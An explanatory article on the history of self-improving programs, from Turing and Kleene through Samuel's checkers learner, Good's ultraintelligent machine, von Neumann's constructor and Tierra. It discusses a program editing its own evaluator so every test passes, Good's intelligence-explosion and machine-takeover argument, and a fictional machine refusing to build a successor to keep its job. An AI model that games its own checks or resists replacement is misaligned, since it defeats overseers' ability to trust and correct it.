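# Early theoretical designs for self-improving programs

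## What a self-improving program is

A self-improving program is a computer program that changes itself to do its work better. The change can range from a single number to the whole program text. Researchers have designed such programs since the 1950s, and the designs look very different from one another. Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb while it worked. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. Both depend on the fact that, in ordinary computers, a program is data like any other.

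### Instructions that a program can overwrite

A program is a list of instructions. Some early computers took that list from plugboards or punched tape, so changing the program meant moving cables or punching a new tape. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as the numbers they work on. Each instruction is stored as a number at an address, so a program that can write to memory can overwrite its own instructions.

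Before the hardware existed, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a "universal" machine, which reads a description of any other computing machine and then does that machine's work. On such a machine, only speed and memory therefore limit what a program that rewrites itself can turn into. The program can also run a candidate replacement as a trial and inspect the output before switching over.

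By 1947 Turing was working on a real machine, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* contains a small example of self-modifying code. To find 1/a, the ACE was to start with a guess u, replace it with u + u(1 − au), and repeat. With a = 3 and a first guess of 0.3, this gives 0.33 and then 0.3333. The difficulty is getting out of the loop. One of Turing's solutions was to compute a quantity that is 0 until |1 − au| falls below 2⁻³¹ and 1 after that, and to add it to the instruction where the program either repeats the loop or leaves it. Adding 1 turns this into a different instruction, which takes the machine out of the loop.

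Later in the lecture, Turing imagined a machine whose instruction tables (his term for programs) could modify themselves until they had "altered out of all recognition" while still producing useful results, perhaps far more efficiently. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. He said that letting a machine alter its own instructions makes learning possible, "but this of course does not get us very far". A program that overwrites its own memory at random will almost always crash. A self-improving program needs a source of sensible changes and a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

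### How a program can get hold of its own text

To redesign itself completely, a program needs its own complete text. This seems impossible at first, because inserting a copy of the text makes the program longer, so the copy is out of date. Updating the copy lengthens the program again, and the copy is still out of date.

There is a way around this, and it also works in English. An example is the instruction *Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it ends up with exactly the sentence they started from. The sentence doesn't have to contain itself, because it uses one phrase twice, once as an instruction and once as material to copy. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine.

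The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now known as the recursion theorem, in 1938. It took up two lines of a short note, as Moschovakis recounts in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. Fenner (2024) gives an easy-to-follow version in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. Let A be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and an ordinary input w. Then there is a program R that, given only w, behaves exactly as A does when given R's own text and w.

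The proof builds R using another program, F. Given the text of any program M, F outputs a new program with two steps: "run M on M's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w." When F is given its own text, it outputs R: "run F on F's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w." Since running F on its own text produces R, r is the text of R, and the second step runs A on R and w. This avoids the regress because R contains only the text of F and computes its own text from that.

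Fenner notes that the theorem holds for any general-purpose programming language, and that a C program only 80 characters long can print its own source code. Another of his exercises is a program that compares its input with its own source code and prints "That's me!" if they match.

In practice, a program can read its own source code by opening the file that holds it, without using Kleene's theorem. The theorem matters because it shows that full self-access involves no paradox, needs no outside help, and extends to whichever part of the program does the rewriting. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use it to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified version of itself. The steps are limited because the simulation might otherwise never finish. Their conjecture,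 which concerns a formal model, is that no system can sustain recursive self-modification without an architecture of this sort. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the modifications are improvements, since it provides a self-modifying program even when the scoring rule is a bad one.

### A sorting program that changes itself

A program that sorts lists of numbers might use two methods. Insertion sort puts each number in its place among those already sorted, which is fast for short lists but very slow for long ones. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, which is faster for long ones. The program uses insertion sort for lists up to a certain length, called the threshold, and merge sort for anything longer. The threshold starts at 10.

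Suppose the program times itself with several thresholds, finds that 24 is fastest, and keeps 24. This is ordinary learning, because the program changed a number but not the rule for changing it (try a few values and keep the fastest). Training a neural network is learning in the same sense, but with billions of numbers instead of one.

The program could also have a routine that proposes edits to its sorting code. One edit makes it skip merging two sorted halves when joining them end to end already gives a sorted list. The program tries the edited version on a thousand test lists, finds that the output is correct and the running time shorter, and overwrites the old code. This is self-modification, in which a program changes its own code, rules, weights or representation while it runs. Read literally, this definition also covers changing the threshold, as its mildest case.

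Next, the proposing routine edits its own code. So far it has swapped and deleted lines at random, and nearly all of its edits have broken something. One edit to the proposer makes it measure where the sorting code spends its time and aim its changes there. If the new proposer finds more good edits per hour than the old one, the program has improved its own ability to improve itself, which is called recursive self-improvement. Researchers call the part of a program that works on the task the object level, and the part that works on the program itself the meta level. Here, the sorting code is the object level, and the proposer and its tests are the meta level.

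Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, put the distinction into two equations, which in slightly simplified notation read:

hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here A is the learning process and h is what the system has learned to do, in this case the sorting code with its threshold. E is new experience. B, the "inductive bias", is the set of choices that govern how h is revised. U is the procedure that revises B, and F is feedback on how earlier attempts went. In conventional machine learning, a person chooses B and it stays fixed. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", B changes but U does not. The second equation is recursive because U appears on both sides.

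By this standard, the sorting program qualifies only because its proposer edits itself and so serves as both B and U. If a separate, unchanging routine edited the proposer, Pu and colleagues would class the program with meta-learning. The criterion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is looser. It requires only that a change the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about, so the version with the unchanging routine would meet it. Neither criterion requires the new proposer to be better than the old one, so a program could meet either by making its proposer worse, which is hardly self-improvement.

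Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a much stricter definition. For him, a recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better" and in theory avoids diminishing returns altogether. He contrasts it with an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3% (the percentages are illustrative), and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The faster compiler still finds the same optimizations as before, only sooner. For a similar reason, he would not count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement, but he would count inventing a better kind of memory. This definition seems too demanding because it includes a prediction about the long run, and a system could get better at improving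 itself for a while and then stall.

Writers also differ on what the "self" includes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says recursive improvement could occur in a whole research operation of AI agents, people and automated evaluators, provided that each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. Yampolskiy calls improvement by mixed teams "indirect", and doubts that "self-improvement" is the right word for programmers building better AI with better tools, because the programmers themselves stay the same.

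### Four questions to put to any design

Two programs that both rewrite their own code can work in very different ways. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) points out that current systems may differ in who proposes the changes and in what feedback is used to decide which ones to keep. Self-improving programs can be compared by asking what can change, what proposes the changes, what test a proposed change must pass, and what stays fixed.

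A description of a self-improving program usually has to specify which parts of itself the program can change. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) distinguishes the learner's update rules, its way of representing things, its architecture, the computing substrate it runs on, and the part that selects and approves edits. Its example is a learner that uses polynomial curves to sort points into two classes. If the learner switches to another fitting method, it searches the same set of curves in a different way. If it raises the degree of the polynomial, it can express curves that it couldn't before. Each increase may appear to improve results on the data at hand, but with no cap on the degree, the curves become flexible enough to fit any data, and a good fit is then no evidence that the learner will do well on new data.

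Yampolskiy describes two sources of proposals, blind search and something more like engineering. A search through every program up to some length is sure to include the best one, but nobody can run it, because an alphabet of 64 symbols allows about 10¹⁸⁰ texts of just 100 characters. The engineering approach requires a system with enough technical competence to design and test its own replacement. In 2015, Yampolskiy saw the question of whether any system can deliberately design something more capable than itself as the field's fundamental open problem.

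The acceptance rule is the test that a change must pass. It relies on an evaluator, the part of the system that measures how good a program or a result is. The sorting program accepts an edit if the output is correct on a thousand lists and the running time falls. A design could instead require a mathematical proof, or only a higher score. Tests like the sorting program's take little computation, but they can miss errors. If the evaluator checks only that the output is in ascending order, an edit that throws away half of every list will pass, because what remains is in order and takes less time to sort.

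The protected core is the part of a self-modifying program that the program cannot change. Without one, the sorting program could edit its evaluator, and the quickest way to a perfect record would be to make every test return "pass". But any mistake in the core is permanent. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursively self-improving system needs unchanging parts, and suggests its goals and its verification module as candidates, by analogy with stretches of DNA that many species share almost unaltered. For designs that let evaluators change, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends tracking those changes as part of the system's history.

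Even fully recursive examples tend to keep some part fixed. Pu and colleagues describe a coding agent, an AI system that writes software, which keeps submitting patches it has not tested. In one variant, it adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests before submitting. In another, it revises the rule that selects examples for its further training to include more cases of missed tests. In the recursive variant, it revises the procedure that revises such rules, replacing a single adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidates. The objective, the acceptance criteria and the resource budget are set from outside and stay the same in every variant.

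### Which change deserves the credit?

An acceptance rule evaluates one change at a time, but the effects of a change can take a long time to show. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1961) called this difficulty the credit assignment problem, a name still in use. A program might make a million internal decisions in winning a game of chess. Minsky thought that giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are more or less independent, and that systems of that kind are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

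Minsky used Friedberg's program-writing program as a cautionary example. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them on tasks such as combining two bits, and after each success made the instructions involved more likely to appear again. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to rewarding individual instructions, which have no merit by themselves, when only a group of instructions that does a job together can earn credit.

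The remedy he endorsed came from Allen Newell, who was working on chess programs. A win, loss or draw alone carries too little information to learn from, so the program should break the game into goals and subgoals and reward any rule that suggested a subgoal the program then achieved. The sorting program could do something similar by timing its merge step separately from the rest. This helps a good deal if somebody has picked the right subgoals, but the program will also reward rules for suggesting subgoals that look sensible and have little to do with winning.

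Self-modification makes it harder to tell which changes helped. Suppose the sorting program has accepted 40 changes in a month and now runs twice as fast. Change 7 edited the proposer. It did not affect sorting speed on the day it went in, so any benefit came through changes 8 to 40, some of which the old proposer might have found anyway. Change 12 may have been useless until change 30 built on it, or the program may be running faster because the lists got shorter. Rerunning the month without change 7 would help, but testing every combination of the 40 changes would take about a trillion reruns.

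The comparison is at least feasible for a single important change. Pu and colleagues propose paired continuations, in which the experimenter copies the system, gives one copy the new improvement procedure, leaves the other with the old one, runs both under the same budget, and compares what they produce. They also want the total resources used to be counted separately, since a better proposer that took a year of computing to find may never save that much computing. A program that has to improve itself while it works, on one machine and in a single run, has no second copy to compare itself with.

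## Learning machines of the 1950s and Good's ultraintelligent machine

### The child machine

Three years after his lecture on the ACE, Turing asked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) how to program a machine for the imitation game, in which a questioner at a teleprinter tries to tell a machine from a person. He estimated that about sixty people working at his pace would need fifty years to write the program, provided none of their work had to be thrown away. He preferred to write a much simpler program, a "child machine", and then educate it. A teacher would reward and punish the machine, making it more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever had led to a punishment. If one child machine learned poorly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place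 of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster.

Turing explained how experience can change a machine's rules even though those rules seem to determine already what it will do after any amount of experience. He argued that learning changes only the less basic rules, which hold for a while, and leaves the others alone. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the sorting program, learning can change the rule "use insertion sort for lists of up to 10" but not the rule "try several thresholds and keep the fastest". Even a program that overwrites every line of itself leaves the processor's rule for carrying out instructions in place.

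This settles the paradox but leaves open how much a designer should make permanent. Turing thought opinions might differ on this. A child machine could start out almost empty, or with a complete system of logic built in. He had taught a few things to a child machine of his own, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

### Friedberg's machine and why it lost to guessing

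Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, designed a learning system that started with very little built in. In the summer of 1957, he used an IBM 704 to simulate a tiny computer called "Herman", together with a "teacher" and a "learner", as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* in January 1958. Whenever a random program of 64 instructions succeeded, the system rewarded its individual instructions. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. Minsky used this system as a cautionary example.

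Friedberg's machine took about a thousand times longer than pure chance, even though a learning rule that taught it nothing should have done about as well as guessing. Part of the explanation is that a small change to a program usually makes either no difference or a very large one, which Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon" after the flat-topped hills. Blind guessing draws a completely new program every time, but Friedberg's machine changed one instruction at a time, so after a failure it went on testing near-copies of the failed program, most of which also failed.

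The task can also make the reward misleading. AND gives 0 for three of the four possible pairs of bits. If each run tests one random pair, a useless program that always answers 0 is rewarded three times out of four, and so are all of its instructions.

In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North tried to repair the design by changing how the machine generated programs and assigned rewards. In some runs, they also gave it a few useful instructions to start with. These changes brought its performance to only slightly worse than chance. They also ran versions that did not score individual instructions, and concluded from the comparison that scoring can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed, arguing that each repair had simply made the search more random and so moved the results closer to those of a random search. The comparison is a fair test of the scoring mechanism within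 that machine, but Minsky was right to ask for a result better than chance before anyone called it learning.

Splitting a problem into parts and solving them one after another worked, but Minsky pointed out that this used no reinforcement. Larger tasks would have made the original method even worse, because more instructions would have to be right at the same time before there was any success to reward, and each success would then reward more irrelevant instructions. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the person who discovered that paper sticks to a comb had been to radio.

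### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who worked on machine learning in his spare time at IBM, gave his program much more to begin with. In 1959 Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that knew the rules, looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backward to the best move, on the assumption that its opponent would always choose the reply with the lowest score. The score was a weighted sum:

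score = P + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

P is the advantage in pieces. Each t measures some other feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move compared with the other, and each w is a weight. The program could change the weights, including their signs. It could also replace terms among the 16 in use with others from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied.

Rewarding the program only at the end of a game would have raised the credit assignment problem, so Samuel gave it feedback on nearly every move. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given the board at its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current position. Samuel called the difference delta. Looking ahead makes up for some of the faults in a crude formula, so he treated the newer score as more reliable. If it was higher, the earlier score had probably been too low, and the terms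 that had counted in the program's favor deserved more weight.

For each term, the program kept a correlation C between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of delta. In slightly rearranged notation, the update after a move was:

C_new = C + (s − C)/N

Here s is 1 if the two signs matched and −1 if they didn't. N started at 16, so that a new term could not rank first after one lucky move, and doubled in steps to 256. With C at 0.2 and N at 16, a match raises C to 0.25 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.125. The term with the strongest correlation then received the largest weight, and the others received proportionally smaller weights, rounded to powers of two. After every move, the term with the lowest correlation got a mark against it. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top of that list replaced it.

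These changes took effect immediately, but Samuel added a second, slower acceptance rule. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha kept learning during the game, while Beta used a fixed formula. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero. This drastic change was meant to free Alpha from formulas that no small change could improve but were far from the best.

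In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor for the first seven games. Later, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end observers described it as a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, though, and Alpha lost five of the last seven games. Samuel then made several changes, including bringing in new terms every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. He warned that the two results were not strictly comparable. Beta had adopted Alpha's formula less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because of a programming error, so Alpha was often playing a weaker opponent.

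A separate version learned by rote, storing about 53,000 board positions with their scores and looking them up when they recurred. It learned to play very good openings, but its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that a significant improvement would take at least 20 times as many positions. The version that adjusted its formula played weak openings but a good middle game, and after 28 games it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one.

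P, the piece advantage, was the only term that learning could not change. If a programmer reversed its sign, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose. A footnote gives another reason for protecting P. The learning process was meant to make the immediate score agree with the look-ahead score, and terms that never vary, such as the number of squares on the board, would produce perfect agreement but no information about checkers. Requiring the score to include P prevented this. It is an early example of fixing part of a learning program so that the program cannot meet its own measure of success in a useless way.

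Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after eight or ten hours of machine time. This advantage did not extend to writing checkers programs. The program could not even invent a new term for its own formula, and Samuel wrote that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to make a program do this.

### Pandemonium

Oliver Selfridge had proposed one such scheme for a different task, pattern recognition. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) described a machine made of many small components, called demons, that work in parallel. Some demons compute features of the input. Others each stand for one possible answer, such as a letter of the alphabet, and "shriek" more loudly the more the features point to that answer. A last demon chooses the answer whose demon is loudest.

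Selfridge's machine was to learn at two levels. It would first adjust the weight of each feature for each possible answer. It would then use those weights to judge the worth of each feature demon and remove the worthless ones. To replace them, it would alter a useful demon at random or combine two useful demons. This process could produce features that nobody had listed, whereas Samuel's program could only choose among features Samuel had thought of. Selfridge's test case was telling dots from dashes in hand-sent Morse code.

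Selfridge chose separate demons partly because it is easier to modify "an assembly of quasi-independent modules" than a machine in which every part affects every other. Friedberg's programs were interdependent in this way, since changing one instruction could ruin the other 63. But separate demons make credit assignment only somewhat easier. A feature that is useful only in combination with another looks worthless until the other exists, and the machine may discard it before then. The procedure for judging and replacing demons also stays the same, however badly it works.

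### Learning of type II

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, thought about machines that could improve such procedures as well. He lectured on the subject at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and IBM issued the text six months later. Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) deals with the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was training to recognize shapes. Good also defined learning in the paper. By his definition, an organization that has an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it.

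The method for modifying the procedure is also a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II. Learning of type II means modifying this method based on experience, again with some tendency to improve it, "and so on" for higher types. He conjectured that successive layers of the brain's cortex correspond to some extent to higher and higher types.

Samuel's experiments involved both kinds of learning, but his program did only the ordinary kind. Samuel did the type II learning himself when he saw that new terms were arriving too quickly and slowed them down, because this improved the procedure that improved the formula. Good's definition is also stricter in one way than the criteria of Pu and colleagues and the survey on test-time intelligence, because it requires the changes to tend toward improvement.

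However, "and so on" leaves a gap, because nothing revises the top level of a machine with three levels of procedure, and adding a fourth level leaves that one unrevised instead. Pu and colleagues' second equation avoids an endless series of levels by having one procedure revise itself. Good did not propose this, and his lecture contains no design for a machine that learns in the type II sense.

Good saw that such a machine would need an evaluator. He wrote that if it could tell when it had found a better way to classify its experiences, it could reward itself and sometimes improve without doing anything in the outside world. A formula can measure how well a classification separates points that fall into clusters, but there was no such formula for most other material. Good thought the machine would need some measure of simplicity, even a poor one, because simpler hypotheses deserve a higher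 initial probability.

Good ended the lecture by predicting that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of, say, $100 million, people could put it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, so that people would no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how.

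He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put its arrival some time between 1972 and 1988. This assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore especially valued work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

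### The first ultraintelligent machine

Good developed these ideas in talks in 1962 and 1963 and then in a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because that work includes designing machines, the first one could produce others better than itself. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that people would be left far behind. He thought it more probable than not that people would build the first one within the twentieth century, but they did not.

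The argument takes up one paragraph, and much of the rest of the paper is about how the first machine might work. Good expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer and an information-retrieval system under its control. Computers might soon be a million times faster than the brain, but the brain has billions of neurons working at once, and he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. Wiring so many units together would be difficult, so he suggested giving many of them a tiny short-range radio. Two neighboring units would be connected when they were tuned to the same frequency, and reinforcement would sharpen the tuning.

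Good drew on the work of the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how such a network could think. In Hebb's theory, a familiar word or idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that fire together for up to about half a second. Good added the *subassembly*, a smaller and more tightly connected group that stays active after the full assembly breaks up, typically for around ten seconds. Subassemblies provide a short-term memory of context. The next assembly to fire depends on current sensory input, the assembly firing now, and the subassemblies still active from earlier assemblies.

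One of his examples is a person reciting the digits of pi. If the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the current digit can't determine the next one, because a 6 is sometimes followed by a 5 and sometimes by another digit. But the last six digits can determine it. For example, 415926 is followed by 5, and if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the same method works for all of them. Subassemblies that fade at different rates would record which digits came up and how long ago, so they could select the right assembly each time.

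In this theory, two assemblies are associated largely through the subassemblies they share. A group of closely associated assemblies can give rise to a new one that represents the whole group, as an assembly for "vehicle" might come from the assemblies for buses and ferries. The machine would form abstract ideas this way. Good said that ensuring this would happen was one of the most vital problems in the design, and he did not solve it.

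A more basic weakness is that his learning rule strengthens active connections whether or not they contributed to a good answer. Each connection has a small number of possible strengths. A connection that helps to make a neuron fire, or to stop it from firing, has a small chance of moving up a step, and one that goes unused for some time has a small chance of moving down. A teacher would also reward and punish the machine, much as Turing's teacher would, but Good did not explain how a reward would reach the connections responsible for a good answer. Minsky had already complained that many people working on random neural nets did not feel the urgency of the credit assignment problem, and his complaint applies to Good's design.

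No part of the network is specifically for self-improvement. The machine would design better machines with the same engineering skill it might use to design a better bridge. Good said that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He therefore described no rule for accepting a successor and no protected core.

### The argument in numbered steps

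With its unstated steps filled in, Good's argument runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, M₁, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So M₁ far surpasses any person at designing machines.
4. A designer that far surpasses people can design a machine, M₂, that is better than M₁.
5. M₂ can design a still better M₃, and so on.
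6. The improvements come quickly enough, and stay large enough, to amount to an explosion.

Good supported the first step partly with an argument about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, then for double the cost it could "fairly probably" be ultraintelligent. He gave no reason for the figure. Samuel had estimated that his rote learner would need at least 20 times as many stored positions, far more than double, to improve its middle game significantly. A different learning method improved the same part of the game without that expense, but the improvement came from a better design, not from spending more money. Good himself cited an estimate that whales have about three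 times as many neurons as people, and commented that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

The third step follows from the first two, but it compares M₁ with individuals. Building M₁ would take many engineers many years and draw on whole industries, and a machine could outdo each engineer separately without matching all of them together. Several copies of M₁ might make up the difference, depending on how many copies people could afford at $100 million or more each and how well the copies worked together.

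Step 4 is the weakest point. Let f(x) be the ability of the best machine that a designer of ability x can produce. People have ability h, and M₁ is the best they can do, so f(h) = m₁, where m₁ is the ability of M₁. Suppose also that a more able designer can produce anything that a less able one can. Since m₁ is greater than h, it follows that

f(m₁) ≥ f(h) = m₁

so M₁ can produce a machine at least as good as itself. It could do this by copying its own blueprints. For an explosion f(m₁) has to be strictly greater than m₁, and being better than people at design doesn't guarantee it. The next improvement may simply be much harder to find than the last one was.

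A very strict reading of Good's definition can close this gap. On this reading, M₁ is better than people at designing machines only if its best design beats theirs. Their best design is M₁, so M₁ must by definition be able to design something better. But this makes the first step much harder to defend. A machine could outdo everyone at mathematics, chess, poetry and nearly all of engineering and still not be ultraintelligent, because it couldn't improve on its own design. Evidence that people could build a machine with those skills is not evidence that they could build one that can also design a better machine than itself.

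Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may add up to very little. Suppose M₂ gains 10 percent of M₁'s ability, M₃ gains another 5 percent, the next machine 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would improve forever but never get more than 20 percent ahead of M₁. If each new machine takes twice as long to design, build and test as the one before, even steady gains will look nothing like an explosion. But if design work gets faster with each generation, the whole series could be over before people had understood the first machine. Good's argument is compatible with all of these cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a later theorist of self-improving AI, treated Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates and asked how much more intelligence a machine can gain by applying the intelligence it has. He called this an open problem.

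Some of Good's conclusions hold even without an intelligence explosion. M₁ by definition far surpasses every person, so human intelligence is left behind as soon as M₁ exists. M₁ is also a better inventor than anyone, which is enough to make it the last invention that people *need* to make. The later steps would determine how much further the machines go and how much warning people get.

Good also considered whether a machine might refuse to design a better one. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused because it didn't want to lose its job. He thought this was no great obstacle, since the machine could instead acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition", nearly the same words Turing had used in 1947. This addresses a machine's worry about being replaced, but not a doubt about whether its improved self would still want the same things.

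### From survival to extinction

Good attached a condition to his remark about the last invention: the first machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is uncomfortable to rely on, because people would need the machine's advice to control it but could trust that advice only if the machine was already cooperative. The condition also covers only the first machine. Each later one would have to be docile too, and Good doesn't explain in the paper what would ensure that.

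Good estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine by starting with an economist's figure of at least £100 billion for John Maynard Keynes's value to the world. He suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that it was uncertain whether this value would be positive or negative. The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make the human race redundant.

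By the end of his career, Good leaned toward the view that an ultraintelligent machine would be harmful. In 1998, when he was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he wrote a short third-person biography of himself for the occasion, which was not read at the ceremony. The filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good's former assistant gave him a copy. In the biography, Good recalled that he had written his paper's opening sentence, about the survival of man, during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote of himself. Virginia Tech, his university since 1967, kept the original sentence when it reissued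 the paper in 2005.

Barrat calls this a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change. Good had named extermination as one of two possible outcomes in 1958, and the biography retracts nothing he had said about the explosion itself. But he had become less confident that people would keep such machines under control. In the IBM lecture he had hoped for a longer transition in which people could adapt, whereas forty years later he expected rival countries to rush into it.

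## Self-replicating automata and evolving programs

### Von Neumann's constructor

Good's argument depends on machines that can design better machines. In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann studied the more basic question of whether a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over a long enough time their descendants can become more complicated. In ordinary factories, though, a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it needs a plan of each part as well as the means to make it. This suggests that each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before.

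Von Neumann presented his solution in 1948. Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, breaks it into three machines and a coded description. Let Φ(X) be a tape that describes some machine X. The constructor, A, reads Φ(X) and builds X from a stock of simple parts. The copier, B, duplicates Φ(X) without interpreting it. The controller, C, first runs B, then runs A, and finally attaches the spare tape to the finished machine and releases it. With M standing for the three machines together, the result is:

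M + Φ(X) → X + Φ(X)

Since X can be any machine, it can also be M itself:

M + Φ(M) → M + Φ(M)

The machine has now reproduced both itself and its tape. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that the tape avoids this because the machine uses it twice, once as instructions and once as data to copy. The self-reproducing English sentence uses its quoted phrase in the same way.

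The double use of the tape also explains heredity. Let D be an extra part, such as an arm, and let the tape describe M + D. If an accident bends the parent's arm, the child still gets a straight one, because the constructor works from the tape, not from the parent. If the accident instead changes the tape to describe a bent arm, the constructor gives the child a bent arm and the copier gives it the altered tape, so its descendants will have bent arms too. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the child unable to reproduce.

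M can also build M + D, which has one more part than its builder. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complication below which machines can only make simpler machines, and above which they can make equally or more complicated ones. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and no exact definition of complication. Much simpler things, including crystals, can replicate, but the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* point out that he was looking for what evolution requires, inherited variation, rather than for the simplest replicator.

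This result is weaker than the one Good needed. The constructor can build a better machine only if a tape already describes one, and new descriptions arise only by accident.

Von Neumann also worked on a version in which the automaton lives on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states. He left it unfinished, and Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits a later researcher, Thatcher, with completing the constructor. It first ran on a computer in 1994, according to Agüera y Arcas, in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*

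### Tierra

Replication is easier for a program than for von Neumann's automaton, because a program is already its own description and the computer carries it out. The biologist Thomas Ray used this to study what happens after replication has begun. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. It found its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time.

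Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, which was part of the trouble with Friedberg's machine. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, none with numeric operands. A program marks places in its code with short patterns of do-nothing instructions, and jumps by searching nearby memory for the matching pattern. Tierra's operating system flips bits at random, and when memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, starting mostly with old ones and those that cause many errors.

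Flipping one bit in instruction 42 can turn the ancestor into the parent of a parasite. The flip changes the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which lack the copying routine. These offspring can still reproduce if an ancestor is nearby, because their search for the missing pattern leads them to the ancestor's copying routine, which they run.

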